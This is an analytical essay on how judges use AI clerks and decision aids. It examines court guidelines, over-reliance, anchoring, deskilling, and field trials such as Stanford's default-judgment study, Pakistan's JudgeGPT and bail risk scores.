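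These questions come closest to testing real authority. If the trace shows that a judge meant to dismiss a claim, and she later allowed it after reading an AI summary, someone could ask what changed her mind. But under the guidelines, the checklist has no normative force and isn't a condition of compliance, and judges may adapt it or set it aside. They also don't have to show the trace to anyone.

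### The courts' case for flexible rules

Courts prefer broad principles partly because AI changes quickly. Missoula Current reports that California's task force decided against recommending a prohibition for this reason. Its chair, appeals judge Brad Hill, joked that experts predict a new AI ability in two years, then say a few months later that it will arrive next week. England's warning about unconvincing chatbots shows how quickly a detailed rule can become outdated. So do unofficial US guidelines on Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, which justify human verification partly on the grounds that, as of February 2025, no known tool had fully solved the problem of invented information.

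The size of the court system is another reason to let courts set different policies. California has 65 courts and around 1,800 judges handling about five million cases, according to Canadian Lawyer's *California Judicial Council implements rule for generative artificial intelligence use in court*. A rural court with two judges and no research attorneys may reasonably want a different policy from the Los Angeles court. Hill said the rule "strikes the best balance between uniformity and flexibility".

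Strict rules can also delay rulings and make cases more expensive for litigants. Sir Geoffrey Vos argued in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026) that AI will deliver justice faster and at more proportionate cost. That is a serious argument for someone who has waited two years for a ruling on unpaid wages. Thomas made a similar case for the US federal courts, where AI turns handwritten appeals from people without lawyers into readable text. This helps judges read litigants' own words, and hardly any of the rules would restrict it.

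Detailed rules are also difficult to write. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that US judicial committees working on separate AI rules for litigation have struggled even to define AI, and were close to shelving the effort by November 2026. Rules for judges face the further objection that administrators shouldn't supervise how an independent judge thinks. A log of everything a judge asked an AI clerk would reveal her doubts, and a government that disliked her rulings might want to read it.

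These are good arguments against a fixed list of approved tools or tasks. They are weaker against requiring a judge to note her provisional view before she opens a draft, since that duty would still make sense as the software changes. The court could keep the note as confidential as her other papers. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that England's pilots have already tested how much human checking AI output needs. At least one judiciary therefore thinks it can measure the quality of checking. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who helped to survey his federal colleagues, told Law360 that the courts had been "woefully deficient" in vetting AI products for judges and in training judges to use them.

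## Who catches the assistant's mistakes

Nearly all the official rules depend on the judge to catch her AI clerk's mistakes. Ordinary court files can't show how often she succeeds. An experimenter can come closer to measuring this by choosing cases with known answers and showing the machine's advice to some people but not others.

### Separating useful reliance from over-reliance

A rise in average accuracy can hide a good deal of over-reliance. Suppose a court tests an AI clerk on 100 cases. Reviewers working alone get 80 right and the clerk gets 90 right, but they make different mistakes:

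| | Unaided reviewer right | Unaided reviewer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk right | 74 | 16 |
| Clerk wrong | 6 | 4 |

A reviewer who copies every recommendation gets 90 cases right. She gains 16 that she would have got wrong alone, which is useful reliance, and loses six that she would have got right, which is over-reliance. A more careful reviewer, who takes all the good advice but keeps her own answer in those six cases, gets 96 right. Both do better than the unaided reviewers, and the difference between them appears only in the ten cases in the bottom row.

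A reviewer can see a case for the first time only once, so researchers usually compare reviewers who had the machine's help with others who didn't. Some of what looks like over-reliance in these comparisons is luck. An aided reviewer may miss a defect because she was tired, while the unaided reviewer who got the same case happened to be alert. Random assignment and a large number of cases even out such differences, but a good machine makes few wrong recommendations, so researchers have few to study.

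*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) treats a judge's automation bias as depending partly on how the experimenter designs the experiment. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, argue that the interface also affects how a judge uses AI output. A rate of over-reliance measured on one task with one tool therefore doesn't describe judges in general.

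### Four minutes a case

Debt cases in Los Angeles County give an unusually clear picture of how many mistakes a court makes without a machine, which is a useful baseline for judging whether people catch a machine's mistakes. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, which it wins without a contest. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond, so defendants rarely point out mistakes and the court's own staff have to find them.

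The county's Superior Court sends up to 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff. Its research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. For example, the file must show who has owned the debt since the original lender wrote it off, and that the company sued within four years of the last payment. A typical file has about 55 pages, so the attorneys have a little over four seconds per page.

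Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have been required to correct before judgment. They estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand wrong default judgments of this kind a year.

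About half of the sample came from judgments the court had already granted, so those cases can't show how often it refuses. The other half came from requests, all of which the court had also granted, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. (The paper puts the number of these requests at 92 in one place and 96 in another.) So before any AI clerk arrived, often nobody in this court was catching the mistakes.

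In fairness to the attorneys, the law students who established the right answers spent about three and a half times as long on each case (14.1 minutes) and still sometimes disagreed. Two students gave the same answer in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement, so the researchers collected three opinions on each case and used the majority answer. Some of the "mistakes" in the audit are probably open to argument.

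### The Stanford trial

The same team, mostly from Stanford, worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an AI system for these reviews. For each requirement, the system retrieves the four or ten pages of the file that seem most relevant. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the passages that bear on the requirement, and ordinary software discards any passage that doesn't appear in the file. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gives a short explanation, with links to the highlighted passages.

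This order of work prevents the system from citing an invented passage, but the model can still misread a real one, and the model can't cite a page that the search failed to retrieve. The researchers say such failures were rare in the cases they used for development.

The researchers recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session. A court attorney helped design the training, which lasted 80 minutes and included practice cases. The researchers then randomly assigned students to work with or without the system's recommendations. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and the website marked anything unfinished as satisfied.

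The students with AI were right 5.3 percentage points more often, averaged across the requirements, and took 25.9% less time. The averages in the last row below are calculated from the published figures.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
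| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The students' error rate fell by almost half, from about 12% to 6%. The largest gains came on requirements that involve searching many pages for one fact, such as a date. For these, the machine does the searching, and the student can check its answer by reading one highlighted line.

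The help also mattered in the serious cases, although there were few of them. Of 11 reviews involving a defect that should have prevented judgment, unaided students rejected eight and aided students nine. Of 18 involving an excessive amount, unaided students noticed 11 and aided students 17. Aided students did slightly worse on problems with the debtor's address, catching 12 of 19 while unaided students caught 13, but a difference of one case could easily be chance.

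Worledge and colleagues compare 204 reviews from each group, 408 in all, but 66 students with 12 cases each would have produced 792. They don't explain the difference.

### How much the students added

The table also shows that the AI alone was right 93% of the time and the students with AI 94%, so the students' checking added about one percentage point on average. Worledge and colleagues note that this advantage was not statistically significant. On whether the amount requested matched the complaint, the students with AI did slightly worse than the AI alone.

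Although the gain was small, the students were still judging the AI's recommendations for themselves. Each group made 1,428 decisions (seven requirements in 204 reviews), and the accuracy figures imply that about 100 of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Worledge and colleagues report that aided students caught most of these mistakes, so they missed at most about 50. But the aided students made about 90 mistakes in total. In the remaining 40 or so, the AI must have been right, and the student either overruled it or ran out of time.

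The students therefore used their own judgment fairly often, but it did almost as much harm as good. A court that only wants correct default judgments would gain about one point of accuracy from the human check. Someone who reserved a judgeship for a human might be more encouraged, since the students kept some real authority over the results.

Worledge and colleagues also found some over-reliance on several requirements, though only in a few cases for each. Students gained more from the good advice they accepted than they lost through over-reliance.

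### From default judgments to appeals

A judge with an AI clerk would probably catch fewer mistakes than these students did. The students had a printed guide, a checklist and more than twice as long per case as the court's attorneys. They also worked with the AI for only one session, and Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that reliance may change over weeks or months. The researchers plan a year-long study in the Los Angeles court, which should be much more informative about whether it does.

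Time may be the most important difference. Going by the published figures, aided students spent about 37 seconds on each requirement, down from 49. For seven requirements, that comes to a little over four minutes, slightly more than the attorneys now spend on a whole case. A court that bought the system to process more requests, and gave its staff two minutes per request, shouldn't expect the same results. Sir Geoffrey Vos, though enthusiastic about AI, warned that if a judge has 1,000 machine decisions to approve, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations", according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026).

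But court attorneys know the task much better than students who learned it that evening. They may recognise a suspicious document at once and use the AI more selectively.

The task is also very different from deciding an appeal. A highlighted line can usually settle whether a complaint gives the date of the last payment, but it can't show that a contract was unfair. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research which found that free-form explanations made people more likely to accept a machine's wrong answers, while explanations that pointed to checkable evidence could make them less likely to. A bench memo contains both kinds of explanation. Its citations help a judge check the facts and precedents, but its argument for affirming may only make her more comfortable with the result.

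Worledge and colleagues summarise earlier trials of tasks closer to a law clerk's. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave some of 59 law students access to GPT-4 for legal drafting. Those with access worked much faster, and the quality of their work changed little or not at all. In a trial with 206 law students reading legal complaints, highlighting important passages cut the time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone didn't save time or improve the work. That finding is useful to any court considering buying six-page summaries, but it dates from 2024, and newer systems may write better ones.

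### Numbers and drafts that pull

A judge can check every fact in a draft and still end up closer to its conclusion than she would have without it. The main evidence for this is research on anchoring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists anchoring, hindsight bias and confirmation bias among the biases studied in judges and jurors.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals roll rigged dice before choosing a sentence, and those who rolled higher numbers chose harsher sentences on identical facts. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich found a similar effect in American judges, who awarded an injured plaintiff less money if they had first considered a meritless motion that mentioned a comparatively low sum.

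Knowing that a number is irrelevant evidently doesn't cancel its effect. Any movement towards a dice roll is a mistake because the roll contains no information about the case, but an AI clerk's proposed award does, so a sensible judge should move towards it to some extent. In the earlier example, where a draft moves an award from $40,000 to $65,000, the change could be an anchoring error or a reasonable response to a precedent the judge had missed. The dice experiment shows that anchoring can affect legal professionals, but it doesn't show how much of the $25,000 increase anchoring explains.

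Drafts may also influence opinions that aren't numerical. In a 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about a contested question with an AI assistant that favoured one side. Both the writers' texts and the opinions they gave afterwards shifted towards that side. The participants weren't judges and had little reason to hold firm views on the question. A judge who has read the briefs should be harder to sway, but the experiment is a reason to doubt that people who edit a draft always keep their own opinion.

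Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study public officials' use of algorithms, describe "selective adherence", in which people follow a machine's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype they already hold. A judge with this habit could truthfully say that she often rejects her AI clerk's recommendations, but she would be rejecting them in the wrong cases, and she would be most likely to miss the clerk's mistakes about unpopular litigants.

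Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, said that judicial independence requires freedom from "hidden dependencies that shape the answer before the judge has fully reasoned", according to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*. She fears that standardised prompts and summaries could gradually lead to standardised outcomes.

None of the experiments above tests this fear directly, because none gives judges a complete AI draft before they decide. Researchers could test it fairly simply by giving 300 judges the same close appeal. Of these, 100 would also get a competent draft to affirm, 100 an equally competent draft to reverse, and 100 no draft. Suppose that 50 of the judges without a draft affirm, compared with 70 who read the draft to affirm and 35 who read the draft to reverse. The choice of draft would then decide the outcome for about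 35 judges in every 100. The test would work even if the case has no agreed right answer, because it measures who controls the result, not whether the result is correct.

### A clerk that ignores sympathy

The mistakes discussed so far are wrong answers to questions that have right ones. But a fully competent AI clerk could still recommend a different result than the judge would choose. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) found this kind of difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and human judges.

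They reused the war crimes experiment described earlier, which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed. The 31 US federal judges who took part decided a simulated appeal. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Of these two factors, only precedent should legally matter.

GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, as law students had in the same experiment, while the human judges responded to sympathy and largely not to precedent. But the experiment had 31 judges, about eight for each of its four versions, so it could detect only large effects, and it used a single, rather unusual case. In Posner's later experiment on a completely different question, which jurisdiction's law applies, the AI models were just as rule-bound, which makes the pattern more believable.

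In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. They report that the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

That article is a small example of the problem. The chatbot Claude wrote it from their paper, and the two professors say they lightly edited the result. Where the draft suggested that AI could be valuable in cases where emotion might cloud human judgment, they added that they doubted there were many such cases. But they left in its claim that the tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. Failed attempts to change one model's behaviour by prompting can't establish that, and the paper's abstract reports only that the attempts failed. The professors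 may agree with the stronger claim, or they may have checked the draft for statements they disliked and missed one that overstated the evidence.

GPT-4o and human judges decide differently, and the fault could be in either. Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge in Missouri, quotes the paper's version of Posner's argument that GPT-4o is probably the worse judge because it decides as law students do. The argument is weaker than it looks, because professionals can be better judges overall and still have picked up a bad habit or two. A Washington Post article, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom may be the same thing.

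A language model can disregard a defendant's likeability and still be influenced by other irrelevant details, such as an employer's prestige. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five newer models short invented cases. In an employment case, the models awarded about one and a half to three times as much compensation when the employer was a prestigious company, although the facts were otherwise the same. For people, the figure was about three times. The models also tended to rate a victim's moral character more generously than people did. This is weak evidence, since the author was at a high school, ran each prompt only about ten times and compared the models with people who had read somewhat different cases.

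### What a systematic difference does to congruence

Who is right about sympathy matters little for real authority. If the judge's informed choice would take account of a defendant's story and the clerk's recommendation does not, congruence is lower, even if every legal scholar agrees with the clerk.

The earlier worked example used a single average for congruence, which hides the damage when disagreements cluster. Suppose a litigant's circumstances would lead the judge away from the strictest reading of the law in ten of every 100 appeals. If the clerk favours the judge's result in 98% of the other 90 appeals but in only 20% of those ten, average congruence is still about 90%.

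If the clerk understands 98% of cases, as the strong clerk did, the judge studies about 12% of her cases under the model's rule. Unless she can pick out the ten sympathetic cases, she will study about one of them. She will sign a ruling she would not have chosen in roughly seven of those ten cases, compared with fewer than two of the other 90. The losers in those seven will mostly be people whose circumstances would have moved her.

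The judge would have trouble noticing the clerk's mistakes. In the 12 cases she studies, she should expect to disagree with the clerk about once, and a single disagreement looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. She could study the sympathetic cases first if the memo identified them, but a clerk that treats the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant is unlikely to include them in a six-page summary.

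A court can't fix this by buying one clerk that matches all its judges, because the judges differ. *Man and machine* cites studies which found extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even when the court assigned the cases randomly. A clerk that suits the strictest judge will be a poor match for the most lenient one. If every judge still defers to it equally, their rulings will become more alike. Litigants may find that fairer, but the lenient judge will have lost most of her authority.

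Some kinds of bias are easier to look for. Worledge and colleagues replaced the defendants' names in 155 files with names that suggest different races and genders, then ran the AI again. Its average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. On a mixed court, someone could similarly change the litigants from humans to digital minds and keep the facts the same. This would detect a clerk that favours one kind of litigant, but not one that is too strict with everyone.

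Posner accepts that machines may produce consistent rulings. But when a case is so evenly balanced that the judge might as well toss a coin, he wants a person to decide it so that others can dispute the result, according to UChicago News. If the AI clerk recommends a result before the judge opens the file, though, that recommendation may effectively settle the case before she considers it.

### Losing the ability to check

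Every experiment so far has tested people who still know how to do the work themselves. *AI искове, AI съдия* reports a speech in which Lord Sales warned that a human supervisor who no longer knows how to do it could gradually turn into a rubber stamp.

The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from medicine. In 2025 researchers in Poland reported on doctors whose clinics had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After the AI arrived, the doctors found growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without it. The researchers compared periods before and after the change rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. If the result holds up, though, experienced professionals can lose part of a skill while still using it regularly.

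A doctor spots a growth on a screen through quick visual attention, which may fade when an AI does the looking. A judge looking for a missing precedent has time to reread a passage and think about it overnight, so her skill might last longer. But she could get worse for years without noticing. A doctor may learn from a later examination that she missed a growth, while a judge may never hear about an argument she overlooked, particularly if the losing side has no lawyer.

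Judges who train with AI from the start raise a different problem, because they never learn the skill that older judges might lose. We can't infer much about a judge with 20 years of practice from an experiment on students who learn with AI, but we may learn a good deal about her successor. Legal Cheek reports that Lord Sales suggested a remedy: as AI improves, "some lawyers may need to be trained without it". He expects law firms to need fewer lawyers but to spend more on training each of them, so that they can properly check the AI's work. Candidates for a reserved judgeship would be an obvious group to train without AI.

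Relying on an AI clerk may affect more than a judge's ability to spot errors. In the war crimes experiment, the professional judges decided differently from the law students, perhaps partly because of their years of practice, though they may also have been a different sort of person to begin with. If practice does change how people judge, someone who spends her career approving drafts that treat cases as a law student would may never develop whatever distinguishes an experienced judge. Her AI clerk's congruence would then be very high, because she would have learned to judge by agreeing with it.

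A court could test whether its judges lose skill when they rely on an AI clerk. Before introducing the clerk, it could give them a few old cases with known mistakes. A year or two later, it could give them equally difficult cases, again without the clerk. Some judges would have to start using the clerk later than others, so that researchers could separate its effect from those of age, workload and changes in the law. The planned study in Los Angeles could include a version of this test for the court's attorneys.

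### Rarer mistakes are harder to see

AI systems are making fewer legal mistakes, though progress on at least one standard test has been modest. GPT-5 scored 84.6% on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, at its launch in August 2025, according to Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5*. In autumn 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *LegalBench leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5, scored 88.56%, which means about a quarter fewer wrong answers. The Stanford trial used GPT-4.1, which is older than both models, so reviewers might now have fewer mistakes to catch if that system were rebuilt.

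Invented cases and quotations, the most visible mistakes, may disappear first. Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes* reports that Vos thought they were "very likely soon to be things of the past". They hadn't disappeared from British courts by 2026. *Inteligența artificială a inventat legi și declarații folosite în instanță* reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases of AI misuse that year, including a $21 million dispute in which a lawyer relied on an invented ruling.

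AI-written filings leave judges less time to check the assistant's work. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society of England and Wales, says that litigants who might once have written three pages can now submit 60 disorganised ones, TRT Haber reports. Such filings push judges towards relying on AI summaries and make mistakes in those summaries harder to spot.

As AI clerks improve, the mistakes they still make are likely to be ones that people miss too. Suppose an early AI clerk gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a careful judge notices 60 of those mistakes, leaving 40 wrong rulings. A much better clerk gets only ten wrong, and she notices two of them, because most involve a subtle omission or a precedent that she doesn't know either. Her checking now reduces the wrong rulings from ten to eight, and she still has to study all 1,000 cases.

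Litigants are far better off with the second clerk, even if the judge never checks anything. Paying for her time is therefore hard to justify on grounds of accuracy, and most of the argument for reserving her seat so that a human would catch the machine's errors is gone. The other reasons for a human seat still require her to study cases, but she has lost one of her main motives for doing so.

The judge may also stop wanting to look for mistakes. Salinas et al. (2026) had law professors compare pairs of answers, and on average the professors preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer to a colleague's about 76% of the time. Some of this may be due to presentation, and the researchers tested how far features such as length, structure and a confident tone could explain the professors' choices. But if the software usually writes a better answer than a professor would, a judge who disagrees with it has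 good reason to suspect that she is wrong.

Even a judge who resists this suspicion will get little practice at catching her AI clerk's mistakes. If the clerk makes one serious mistake in every 200 cases and she fully studies 20 cases a month, she will come across a mistake about once every ten months, assuming she recognises it. In between, she will do nearly 200 careful reviews that turn out to be unnecessary.

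## Field studies of sitting judges given machine advice

Experiments can measure how often people accept a wrong recommendation, but they may not reflect the conditions of a working judge, who has hundreds of other cases waiting and can close the program at any time. The largest study of judges under these conditions was in Pakistan. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial of JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for trial courts, with 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges.

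The 1,559 judges had volunteered through the Federal Judicial Academy. Of these, 1,197 got JudgeGPT and a course on using it in court work, 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its district courts have weak research and drafting support. For most of the judges who used it, JudgeGPT was probably more like a first assistant than a replacement for a human clerk.

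### The tool and the course

JudgeGPT is a chatbot that searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, which the researchers cut into passages of roughly 750 words. For each question, it finds the ten passages whose words match best and gives them to one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases it has received. The answer comes with footnotes that open the passages, so the judge can check them.

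This should make invented cases less likely, but a keyword search can miss a precedent that makes the same point in different words.

Elliott Ash, one of the researchers, taught the targeted course in six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources. He warned them especially about open-ended legal questions, where the model is most likely to make things up. The general course was just as long but covered search tools, machine learning and bias, with no practice on JudgeGPT.

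### Use and quality

Training greatly affected how much judges used the tool. By the fortieth week, judges who took the targeted course had typed just over 200 prompts each on average, while those who took the general course had typed fewer than 50.

The table gives three other results. The margins of error are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | General course, no JudgeGPT | Change with JudgeGPT and targeted course | Change with JudgeGPT and general course |
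| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge says she uses generative AI at least weekly | 55% | +13 points (±10) | +6 points (±13) |
| Share of opinion text that a detector attributes to AI | 15% | +9 points (±8) | +28 points (±32) |
| Later opinion rated better than an earlier one by the same judge | 42% | +17 points (±17) | +40 points (±66) |

More than half of the judges without JudgeGPT still used generative AI every week, presumably through products such as ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how these judges would have worked without any AI.

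The increase in AI-written text suggests that some judges used JudgeGPT to draft opinions. But this result comes from only 191 judges, and a more cautious statistical test can't rule out that JudgeGPT had no effect on the amount of AI-written text.

Another GPT model rated quality by comparing opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. As a check, two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 pairs without knowing which opinion came first. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. So the model's ratings are about as reliable as a lawyer's, but neither is very reliable. Judges also submitted the opinions themselves as part of the course, and may have picked ones they were proud of.

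According to an appendix to the paper, access without targeted training may lower the quality of opinions. The table doesn't support this, since the estimate for judges given only access is positive and far too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

### Where the extra cases came from

Pakistan publishes court statistics by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues calculated what share of each district's judges got JudgeGPT and the targeted course in March 2024, and tested whether districts with a larger share resolved more cases that year. At the median share, about 20% of judges, they estimate 1,848 extra resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%.

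The estimate stayed positive whichever region the researchers left out, and it was far larger than the estimates they got by randomly reshuffling who had received the tool.

However, the estimate implies a surprisingly large effect for each judge. The average district has about 20 judges, so a 20% share is four judges, and each would have resolved about 460 extra cases in 2024, or more than two for every prompt she typed. This is possible, because one prompt can produce a standard order that a judge reuses in a hundred similar cases, and the course may have helped her in other ways. But it seems more likely that the estimate includes the effect of something besides JudgeGPT.

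One possible explanation is the judges' enthusiasm. Access to the tool in March 2024 was randomized among volunteers, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random. A district with many keen judges may also have had other plans for clearing its backlog. The researchers accounted for the number of judges and vacancies in each district, but not the number of volunteers. However, they found that districts with more exposure looked similar to the others beforehand.

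The result also calls for caution because the number of resolved cases varies widely from year to year. Pakistan's lower courts closed 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024. The researchers had figures for only one year after the first judges got the tool, 2024. Their method subtracts the national increase, but if the increase happened to be larger in districts with more volunteers, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to the tool.

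The measure of exposure also seems wrong. It should be the share of a district's judges who got the tool, so it can't exceed 1, but the paper's summary statistics list an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. If those values went into the main calculation, a few extreme districts could account for much of the result. When the researchers instead used the logarithm of the number of trained judges, the estimate was still positive, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the version with the most controls.

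According to the trial's analysis plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), only the last 580 judges to sign up were randomly divided among all three groups. The 979 who signed up earlier all got the tool and the targeted course. The researchers randomly chose 487 of them to get both in early 2024, and gave both to the other 492 that September.

Every judge who took the general course therefore came from the later sign-ups, while most judges who took the targeted course came from the earlier ones. The earlier volunteers reported heavier workloads and more confidence in their legal research. In a fairer comparison, using only the later sign-ups, the share of frequent AI users was about 8 percentage points higher for the targeted course, with a margin of error of 13 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

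Mehmood and colleagues built the tool they tested, although they declare no competing financial interests and registered the trial in advance. They listed faster case resolution as an aim in the registered plan, but the main outcomes didn't include the district case counts later used for the headline result.

Judges reported spending about 16 hours a week on research and writing, and JudgeGPT didn't measurably change this. At 115 cases a month, which the researchers take as normal, that comes to 37 minutes a case. If the extra cases are real, a judge who resolves a third more in the same hours has 27 minutes for each. The software may account for some of the ten-minute difference by typing for her, but she may also be reading less.

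The appeals figures can't show which it is. A litigant who never learns that the judge skipped part of the file has no reason to appeal on that ground. The count also covers only appeals heard by other judges in the same court, some of whom may have been using JudgeGPT too. Appeals to higher courts can take years.

### What the judges asked for

The chat logs are the closest thing the trial has to a measure of hollowing. An AI model read what each judge typed, without JudgeGPT's replies, and classified each conversation by what she seemed to want. The table gives the average across 805 judges, with examples based on the researchers' own. (The published averages don't quite add up to 100%.)

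| What the judge wanted | Average share of conversations | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 55% | What is the time limit for a review application? |
| "Substantive AI Delegation" | 18% | Is the accused in this smuggling case entitled to bail? |
| A task she had fully specified | 17% | Simplify this judgment for the litigants |
| Feedback on her own work | 4% | Critically analyse my draft |
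| Unclear | 2% | A fragment of text |

Substantive delegation means giving the software the facts and asking it to decide the case, supply the reasoning or write the opinion, with little guidance from the judge. In one conversation, a judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked "what should be the fate of case?" The median judge delegated in 12.5% of conversations, but some delegated much more often, which raised the average to 18%.

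The 18% is a share of the judge's conversations with JudgeGPT, not of her cases. A judge who typed 200 prompts in 40 weeks had about 70 conversations, and 18% of those is about 13. She would have decided roughly 1,060 cases in the same period, so even if each of the 13 conversations concerned a different live case, she handed over a little more than 1% of her cases.

Some of the conversations probably weren't about live cases. The course included five assignments that required AI, and judges used the tool most heavily in the months they were taking the course. The researchers don't say that they removed homework from the logs.

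The classification may also miss some delegation. The categories count a judge who asks whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit as only seeking information. But if her case depends on the answer and she doesn't check it, JudgeGPT's answer has decided the case. The classifier's instructions also treat "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order" as a task in which the judge has already done all the thinking, even though she has chosen only the result and left the software to find the reasons.

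The opposite error is also possible. A judge who pastes in the facts and asks for a judgment may have decided the case during the hearing and left her conclusion out of the prompt.

Mehmood and colleagues report that targeted training made judges more likely to decide a case themselves and ask JudgeGPT to carry out the decision. It is harder to say whether judges also handed over fewer decisions, because the paper plots the effect on delegation in an appendix but doesn't discuss it in the text. The targeted course raised use about fourfold, so the number of delegated decisions would have risen unless the share of requests that delegated a decision fell by at least three-quarters. Trained judges may well have delegated a smaller share of their requests but more decisions in total.

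Nobody recorded whether rulings followed JudgeGPT's advice. The platform stored the conversations, so researchers could find those where a judge asked who should win and compare the answers with her rulings. Frequent agreement would be as ambiguous as it was for the German lay judges, but frequent disagreement would show that judges can ask the software to decide a case without following its answer.

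Judges don't seem to have become dependent on this tool. The number who logged in each month peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234, out of 1,531 account holders, by May 2026. They may have lost interest or moved to better chatbots, where the researchers can't see what they ask.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes the trial's productivity gains as probably a minimum, because newer models write better and make fewer mistakes than GPT-4. That may be true of speed, but judges also have more reason to accept a better model's answers, so delegation could also rise above the low rate seen in Pakistan.

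### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Judges have had a simpler kind of machine advice for much longer: risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Most scores come from fairly simple formulas applied to a few recorded facts, such as age and criminal record. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts consult before trial, uses nine factors.

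Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of machine advice in a working court, with 1,891 cases. According to *Man and machine*, judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Seeing it did not significantly change how often they released people who went on to reoffend, or how often they were needlessly strict with people who would not have reoffended.

A judge would often have set the same bail without the software, so the 70% doesn't mean that it decided 70% of the cases. If judges who never saw the recommendation matched it 65% of the time, the software would have changed roughly one decision in 20.

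The overrides may well have been sensible. A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the assessment's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges working alone, and that the assessment recommended cash bail when it wasn't needed.

Judges in Virginia also kept a good deal of control. In 2003 the state introduced a risk score for sentencing, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argued in a brief on Virginia and Kentucky that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that Virginia judges responded to the score but systematically departed from its recommendations. They detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

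Whether those departures helped depends on the goal of sentencing. In the researchers' simulation, strictly following the recommendations would have sent fewer people to prison and shortened sentences, but slightly more people would have reoffended. Judges used their real authority to be more lenient than the score suggested for reasons related to age, marriage and employment. They also gave Black defendants longer sentences, so some of them may have used that authority to discriminate.

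In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. If familiarity with a machine made judges defer to it more, one would expect the opposite.

Measuring whether an override helped is difficult because when a judge jails someone rated safe by the score, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed crimes if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang partly overcame this problem by using courts' random assignment of cases, which means strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

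Some of the 62 bail judges in one study did better than the algorithm. These judges seem to have made good use of facts the score left out. They were less likely to release defendants whose case reports mentioned aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse also looked beyond the score, but gave weight to things that predicted very little, such as an address in another state.

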